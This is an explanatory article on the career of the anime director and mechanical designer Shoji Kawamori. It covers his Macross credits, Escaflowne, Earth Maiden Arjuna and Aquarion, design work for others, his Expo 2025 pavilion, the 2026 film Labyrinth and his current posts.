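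In later interviews about his film *Labyrinth*, which opened in January 2026, Kawamori discussed smartphones. In Anitrendz's *To Macross’ Shoji Kawamori, The Smartphone Is as Awe-inspiring as a Giant* (2025), he compared the phone to the Valkyrie because both expand what ordinary people can do. He told Nguyen, in *Shoji Kawamori on Smartphones, Giant Robots, and the Hidden Power*, that technology is "very alluring" and that most people don't realise this is part of the danger. He was talking about phones, so the remark does not show his opinion of AI.

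### Macross 7, Zero, Frontier and Delta

Kawamori's role changed from one production to the next. These are his credits as listed on his website, with the credited director or directors of each production.

| Work | Kawamori's credit | Director |
|---|---|---|
| *Macross 7* (TV, 1994–95) | Original Story, Supervisor, Mecha Design | Tetsurō Amino |
| *Macross Zero* (OVA, 2002–04) | Original Story, Director, Mecha Design | Kawamori |
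| *Macross Frontier* (TV, 2008) | Original Story, Executive Director, Story Composition, Mecha Design | Yasuhito Kikuchi, under Kawamori |
| *Frontier* films (2009, 2011) | Original Story, Director, Script, Mecha Design | Kawamori |
| *Macross Delta* (TV, 2016) | Original Story, Executive Director, Script, Valkyrie Design, Storyboard | Kenji Yasuda, under Kawamori |
| *Delta* films (2018, 2021) | Original Story, Director, Script, Valkyrie Design, Storyboard | Kawamori |

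"Original Story" probably stands for *gensaku*, a credit for the concept behind a work, not necessarily for writing the scripts or directing. So on television, Kawamori supervised while someone else directed, and he later directed the film versions of *Frontier* and *Delta*.

The website's list of credits is weak evidence for how much of the scripts and storyboards Kawamori did himself, though he certainly directed the *Delta* films and designed the planes. The list also credits him with "Valkyrie Design" on *Last Hope*, *Aquarion Logos* and *AKB0048 next stage*, which are not *Macross* works and have no Valkyries. Someone seems to have pasted the same line of credits into several entries, and the entries for the *Delta* series and films have almost exactly that line.

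Kawamori planned the concept of the 49-episode **Macross 7** and supervised the series, while Amino directed the episodes. Its hero, Basara, is a rock singer who flies a Valkyrie into battle but refuses to shoot. He plays his guitar at the enemy, which infuriates nearly everyone on his own side. In the first series the military used Minmay's songs as a weapon, whereas Basara only wants the enemy to listen. The series also led to a short cinema film in 1995 and a four-part OVA sequel, *Macross Dynamite 7*, in 1997–98. Kawamori's credit on the sequel also includes story composition.

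*Macross Zero*, the first *Macross* work from the studio Satelight, takes place in 2008, before the original series, on a Pacific island whose people keep their old customs. Kawamori directed it without a co-director. He added myth to the series through the island's legends, which turn out to be about the Bird Human, a machine that an ancient race left behind to destroy humanity if people were still at war. The animators used computer graphics for the Valkyries, which had been drawn by hand in earlier productions. The subject was close to Kawamori's own history. He told Nguyen that he had spent more than forty years looking for ways to combine the nature and traditional arts of Toyama with the technology of Yokohama. *Zero* won the grand prize for original video at the Tokyo Anime Awards in 2004.

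The two singers in *Macross Frontier* are Sheryl, who is already a star, and Ranka, a schoolgirl who wants to become one. They compete for the audience and for the same young pilot while insect-like aliens attack their fleet of colony ships. The producers held a nationwide audition for the role of Ranka and chose Megumi Nakajima, who was 18.

*Frontier* has more prizes on Kawamori's list than any other *Macross* work. In 2009 it won the grand prize for television at the Tokyo Anime Awards, where Kanno won the music award. That year it also won the media prize at the Seiun Awards, which Japanese science-fiction fans vote on. The second film, *Sayonara no Tsubasa* (2011), won best theatrical work at Animation Kobe. These prizes came from both juries and fans, and a large team earned them. Kawamori told Full Frontal, for instance, that the French designer Stanislas Brunet had designed the stage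 in the second film. The list covers only 1997 to 2013, so the absence of *Do You Remember Love?*, *Macross Plus*, *Macross 7* and *Delta* doesn't show how they were received.

The singers in **Macross Delta** are Walküre, a five-woman group who perform on the battlefield because their music calms people infected with a disease that sends them into a rage. Kawamori told Anime Corner that he had built the series around teamwork, with the heroes, their enemies and the Valkyries each forming a team. The 2018 film mostly compiles the series, with some changes. The second film, *Zettai LIVE!!!!!!* (2021), tells a new story, and cinemas showed it with a short *Frontier* film that Kawamori also directed.

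Kawamori was in the middle of making *Zettai LIVE!!!!!!* when Hirabayashi interviewed him in 2020. He said the storyboards, which he called the blueprint of the whole film, had been ready for several months, and he was now checking the work of the animators, the computer-graphics and background artists, and the musicians.

Manga Entertainment sold *Macross Plus* in Europe and North America in the 1990s, but most of the other works had to wait for the 2021 rights agreement. Disney+ began streaming many of them in 2024. Kawamori told Eisenbeis (2025), in *Crafting a Film About Social Media-Induced Trauma with Macross Creator Shōji Kawamori*, that he was glad overseas release was finally possible, but that he could have done much more had it been possible ten or twenty years earlier.

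### The next Macross

In June 2023 the franchise announced a new animation project at Sunrise, the studio best known for *Gundam*. Cambosa noted in *Macross Gets New Animation Project by Sunrise* that the announcement named no staff or cast. In March 2025 the producers opened an audition for the new singer or singers to women and girls aged 13 to 22 living in Japan. Hodgkins (2025) reported in *New Macross Anime Holds Songstress Audition Contest* that the record labels Flying Dog and Lantis were in charge of the music, but did not name a director. Neither report names Kawamori. When a reporter at the 2024 round table asked him about his recent collaborations with Sunrise, he talked about older series and said he owed the studio a lot.

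A new project also marks the tenth anniversary of *Delta* in 2026. Mattway's *Macross Delta Anime Celebrates 10th Anniversary with New Project* describes a trailer with a new illustration by the character designer, Chisato Mita, but mentions no role for Kawamori. His last confirmed work as a *Macross* director is still the pair of films from 2021.

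## What has he made outside Macross, and what are his roles in 2026?

Kawamori's best-known series outside *Macross* is *The Vision of Escaflowne*, a 26-episode fantasy that Sunrise made for television in 1996. He told Full Frontal that it took him four or five years. He wanted it to differ from the usual robot anime, so he ruled out outer space and the military. He said few anime at the time had a fantasy setting, apart from *Aura Battler Dunbine*. He also wanted a main character who did not pilot the robot.

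Hitomi is a schoolgirl who runs track and tells fortunes with tarot cards. A pillar of light carries her to Gaea, a world where the Earth is visible in the sky. Van, a young king there, pilots Escaflowne, a suit of armour that can turn into a dragon. Kawamori considers Hitomi and Van joint leads.

In *Gundam*, psychic gifts make some pilots deadlier than others. Kawamori wanted the gifts in *Escaflowne* to do what the songs do in *Macross*, so people use them "to feel" and not to destroy. Hitomi has visions and can find hidden things with her pendant. When enemy machines turn invisible, she senses where they are and Van attacks them, so her gift still indirectly helps to destroy things. The gift also frightens her, and she comes to suspect that her fear is making the bad visions come true.

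Kazuki Akane directed the series, while Kawamori worked on the story composition and supervised. Kawamori told Osmond that the team had used his ideas well and that Akane "added a samurai flavor". He gave no examples, but Van, a sword fighter who learned from an old master, would fit. Osmond had also read that the character designer, Nobuteru Yuki, changed the knight Allen from a hunk into a slender hero like those in girls' comics. Kawamori couldn't really remember and said he lets character designers draw freely. His website also credits him with mecha design, but it lists the series under films, and reference works usually name Kimitoshi Yamane as the mechanical designer.

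In the same year, Kawamori wrote, directed and storyboarded *Spring and Chaos*, a television film about the poet Kenji Miyazawa in which the characters are cats. It won a Hoso-Bunka Foundation award in 1997.

### Earth Maiden Arjuna

*Earth Maiden Arjuna* (2001) is the most openly ecological of his series. Kawamori conceived and directed it, planned the story and worked on the scripts. He took the framework from the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture in which Prince Arjuna doesn't want to fight an army that includes his relatives. His charioteer, the god Krishna, talks to him about duty. Kawamori told Full Frontal that he wanted to move this conversation to a futuristic setting and make it about the balance between technology and ecology.

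Kawamori's version of Arjuna is Juna, a teenage girl who dies in a motorcycle accident. A boy named Chris, who stands in for Krishna, offers to bring her back if she helps save the planet. She gains a warrior's powers and uses them against the Raaja, enormous worm-like creatures that other people can't see. Chris is dismayed when she simply kills them.

The series gradually shows that the damage comes from the way Juna and everyone she knows live, so killing monsters treats only a symptom. Juna gets lost in the mountains and meets an old man who grows food without ploughing or chemicals. Back in the city, she can sense how her hamburger was made and can hardly eat it. Other episodes deal with nuclear power, medicine and genetic engineering. The Raaja turn out to belong to the same living planet as Juna, which is probably where the series comes closest to the Gita, since she too is fighting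 her own family. Near the end, plastics and other oil products break down, and Japanese cities quickly stop working.

The argument in *Arjuna* that there is no outside enemy to defeat is good, and unusual for a series about a girl with a magic bow. But the series covers too many subjects for its 13 episodes, and its characters often lecture. Kawamori told Comics Beat that people have sometimes criticised him for trying to fit too much in, which he blamed on limits to the number of episodes. He also said that his ecological and spiritual themes weren't necessarily deliberate. That is hard to believe of *Arjuna*, though he may have been speaking of his work as a whole.

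Kawamori told Full Frontal that Hinduism itself appealed to him less than its idea of many gods, which he connected with the idea that a question can have several answers.

### Aquarion

Kawamori returned to robots with *Genesis of Aquarion* (2005), which he directed. In the series, winged beings called Shadow Angels harvest humans for their life energy, and the defence depends on three aircraft, Vector Sol, Vector Luna and Vector Mars. Each has its own pilot and can fly and fight alone. The three can also line up in the air, lock together and unfold into the giant robot Aquarion. The leading aircraft forms the head and its pilot takes the main control, so changing which one leads gives three different robots, each with its own strengths.

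The pilots, called Elements, have supernatural powers that the robot can use. When their aircraft combine, their minds and senses join too. They feel each other's pain, as well as a pleasure that the series uses for unsubtle sexual comedy. Pilots who distrust each other fight badly or cannot combine at all, and a new understanding between them can give the robot a new attack. Much of their training therefore has little to do with flying. The commander sets them odd exercises meant to change how they see themselves or a rival.

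In *Aquarion Evol* (2012), an academy separates male and female pilots and forbids them to combine, and the story begins when some of them do it anyway. Kawamori was chief director and Mari Okada wrote the scripts. Kawamori told Comics Beat that someone had introduced them while he was gathering staff, and that he was struck by her good sense for characters and their emotions. They also worked together on *AKB0048* (2012–13), about successors to the real pop group AKB48 who perform on planets where the authorities have banned entertainment. Its second season received a jury recommendation at the Japan Media Arts Festival.

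Yoko Kanno's music helped make *Aquarion* famous. When Kawamori described the first series to her, he mentioned that the enemy leader had to go back 12,000 years to retrieve a lost love letter, and she said, "oh, that's it!" The theme song's refrain is about having loved someone for 12,000 years.

Kawamori was less involved in the later *Aquarion* series. He was original creator and supervisor of *Aquarion: Myth of Emotions* (2025) and designed its robot, while Kenji Itoso directed. His website lists him as director of *Aquarion Logos* (2015), but that entry is one of those with the pasted "Valkyrie Design" credits, so it is weak evidence that he directed the series.

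### Designing for other people

Kawamori has designed machines for many films, games and products that he did not help write. He designed cars for the racing series *Future GPX Cyber Formula* (1991) with small television sets in mind. Dong (2024) reports in *From Macross to Scooters* that Kawamori told a fan at the Anime Expo convention that viewers would miss fine detail, so each car needed a silhouette they could recognise at once. He and his colleagues also thought the cars would race badly if they were too light, and the parts that let them transform added the weight they needed.

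For *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), Mamoru Oshii's film about a cyborg police officer, he mainly designed attack helicopters and a gunship. He told Campbell that he had imagined the wings of hawks and eagles and added "a bit of Russian flavour". For *Eureka Seven* (2005), his designs included the Nirvash, a robot that surfs through the air on a board and can fold into a car. *Armored Core*, a 1997 game for which he did concept and mecha design, posed a different problem, because players build their own robots by swapping heads, arms and legs. (His website dates it to 1998.)

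Kawamori designed the exterior of Sony's robot dog, the AIBO ERS-220 (2001), and Sony provided the machinery and software. He has since designed a smartwatch for Sony and an electric kickboard scooter for AVIOT, an electronics company. Dong watched him talk about the scooter for several minutes at Anime Expo, where the audience responded with "muted enthusiasm and mild bewilderment".

Kawamori got two later jobs through people who knew him or his work. Masahiko Minami, the head of the studio Bones, had worked with him on *Escaflowne*. Kawamori designed the machinery for Bones's *Dragon Pilot: Hisone and Masotan* (2018), about dragons that disguise themselves as fighter jets. Shigeto Koyama's dragon designs took a while to arrive, so Kawamori had to guess what the animals would look like and how they might shrink into a plane. For the game *Devil May Cry 5* (2019), whose director was a *Macross*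 fan, he designed eight mechanical hands that turn into weapons. The director wanted transformations that could really work, even though the hands were small and the weapons had to be big.

His part in *Cowboy Bebop* (1998) is less clear. He told Osmond that he had attended the original concept meeting with Watanabe and Nobumoto, his colleagues from *Macross Plus*. In one of the best-loved episodes, the characters hunt for an obsolete video player, and Kawamori laughed that he owned five or six. But when Osmond asked whether he had come up with the episode's most moving scene, in which Faye watches a tape of her younger self, he couldn't really remember.

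### Nature, technology and drawing by hand

Kawamori told Full Frontal in 2019 that people had found his position hard to understand because he liked both nature and advanced technology, and that some had asked him to choose. He wanted to show that the two "should and could coexist". In Vector Vision's *An ecosystem talk session linked to the theme of 'LIVE EARTH JOURNEY'* (2024), he said he still loved the latest technology and design but felt "an imbalance" unless people also connected with nature. He also recalled the sparkling eyes of children he had met in remote parts of China and along the Silk Road. *Arjuna* is much harsher about modern life than Kawamori is in these remarks or in his own habits. He told Campbell that he likes to take an occasional "no interface day" away from all devices but wouldn't stand in the way of new technology.

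Also in 2019, he predicted that hand-drawn animation would become a traditional craft like kabuki or noh, two old forms of Japanese theatre. He told Campbell that it would be heading that way in about 10 or 20 years, because so much depends on each artist's skill. He told Kotaku Australia that it would continue for the next ten years and become more difficult over the next 20 or 30. He estimated then that about 80 per cent of the staff still drew by hand.

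He wasn't hoping for this, and said he was still very fond of hand drawing. He worried that Japanese studios that switched entirely to computer graphics would make work that looked like everyone else's, and he preferred a mixture of 2D drawing and 3D. In 2024 he told the Anime Expo audience that, with AI "looming", it might become harder to persuade people to learn 2D drawing. It is too early to judge his forecast for the 2030s, but his next film used 3D models for all its characters.

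### The pavilion in Osaka

Much of Kawamori's recent work has been for Expo 2025, the world's fair in Osaka, where he was one of eight producers with a "signature pavilion". His interest in world's fairs goes back to Expo '70, also in Osaka. SHIFT (2025) reports that his visit at the age of ten (the article says eleven) was a "deculture", the alien word for extreme shock in *Macross*.

His pavilion was called Live Earth Journey in English and いのちめぐる冒険, roughly "an adventure through the cycle of life", in Japanese. Its motto, いのちは合体・変形だ！ ("Life is combination and transformation!"), borrows the vocabulary of toy robots. It describes how a seed becomes a vegetable, someone eats it, and it becomes part of a human body. He wanted visitors to stop putting human beings at the centre.

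The main attraction was a theatre for 30 people at a time. Visitors put on headsets that first mixed computer images with the real room and then replaced it, taking them through a food chain on the scale of the universe. Kanno worked on the music, according to Vector Vision's *Deep Vision "499seconds My Gattai"*. *Gattai* means "combination", and sunlight takes about 499 seconds to reach the Earth, which probably explains the number.

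The Life Orb, a glowing sphere of fish, birds, insects, fungi and other forms of life, hung outside. Another exhibit used photographs of wild plants and animals that the public had posted through Biome, a Kyoto company that monitors biodiversity. By October 2024 the project had more than 1.5 million posts, and the organisers chose 29 rare species to show without revealing where they lived.

Kawamori produced the pavilion with help from several companies. Vector Vision's *いのちは合体・変形だ! EXPO 2025 大阪・関西万博 河森 正治 シグネチャーパビリオン「いのちめぐる冒険」* lists Vector Vision as general manager, Bascule as exhibit planner and Office Shogo Onodera as architect. The building looked like a pile of blocks, to suggest microorganisms joining to form more complex life.

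The blocks also made the building easy to take apart. Vector Vision announced in *Expo* (2026) that it had found 31 places to take the building's cells and would begin crowdfunding on 27 February to move and revive the theatre. By November the theatre was running in the park on the site of Expo '70, with a nationwide tour planned.

### Labyrinth

Kawamori directed *Labyrinth* (迷宮のしおり), which opened in Japan on 1 January 2026, and designed its machines. Mateo (2026), in *Shoji Kawamori's Labyrinth Anime Film Unveils English Dub Cast, Trailer (Updated)*, calls it Kawamori's first feature-length animated film not based on an existing franchise. Taichi Hashimoto wrote the screenplay. The original story is credited to four companies, Slow Curve, Vector Vision, GAGA and Fuji Television, and not to Kawamori, but Vector Vision's *Shoji Kawamori's Latest Theatrical Anime "Meikyu no Shiori" to Premiere*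 traces it to his idea of the smartphone as "another self" that stores a person's history.

Shiori, an anxious schoolgirl in Yokohama, falls down some stairs while filming a dance video, and her best friend posts it anyway. Her phone cracks, and she finds herself inside it, in an empty copy of the city where lost people turn into the chat stickers that best match their personalities. If her battery runs out, she will become one too. A confident double takes over her life and tries to collect 100 million likes, which would make the double the real Shiori. A music producer plans to replace everyone with an ideal self in the same way, and giant robots eventually appear.

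Many English-language critics disliked *Labyrinth*. Rotten Tomatoes' *Labyrinth* listed only ten critics' reviews in late October 2026, 20 per cent of them positive. Cormack, in *Labyrinth Anime Film Review*, gave the film a C. He found the plot a mess and the computer-animated characters doll-like, but he enjoyed watching it with a festival audience that kept laughing, perhaps at moments Kawamori didn't intend to be funny. TheWrap's *'Labyrinth' Review* makes a more interesting criticism, that the film warns against needing other people's approval but lets Shiori escape only once her friends approve of her.

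Other critics were kinder to *Labyrinth*. Scrmbl's reviewer thought it blunt but entertaining, with a sincere message about human connection, and Free Malaysia Today's *Getting lost in this 'Labyrinth' can be rather fun* (2026) is also favourable. Even the harsher critics mostly thought it had too many ideas, as people had said of his earlier work.

### His posts in 2026

On 8 October 2024, Kawamori succeeded Tomino as head of the Anime Tourism Association, which works with local governments to choose places for fans to visit. His Japanese title, *kaichō*, can mean president or chairman. Tomino admitted at the handover that he had at first disliked the idea of anime tourism.

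Kawamori's newest roles continue the ecological work. In a press release dated 19 November 2026, CLASS EARTH, a company that makes educational projects about biodiversity, calls him supervisor of Earth Saver Farm, an exhibit for GREEN×EXPO 2027. This international horticultural fair opens in Yokohama on 19 March 2027, and local pupils preparing for it have studied abandoned bamboo groves and food security. The company also names him as animation supervisor of 地球のラテール, or *Latair the Earth*. Neither title means that he directs the work, and the release doesn't describe his duties. The release announced that he would speak on 26 November at a primary school near the fairground, where the older pupils would try the theatre from Osaka in their gym.

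That release doesn't mention the tourism association, but its profile of him is only a few lines long, so the omission is weak evidence that he has left the association. It doesn't mention Satelight either. Some reference works still call him "executive director" at the studio, but this may be a misreading of the "Executive Director" credits on his website. Satelight staff helped with interviews he gave in 2019, and the studio was a partner in the pavilion. Neither fact shows that he holds a post there now, and his recent profiles don't list one.

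Vector Vision, a company founded in 2017 that manages creators and plans films, now presents him to the public. Its *Shoji Kawamori Creative Exhibition* calls him "our creator". The company's 2024 announcement describes it as "led by" him, but its legal head is Masako Iwamoto, who was also a producer of *Labyrinth*. "Led by" may be a loose translation, since the English news on the same website has called him "Masaharu", another reading of the characters in his first name.
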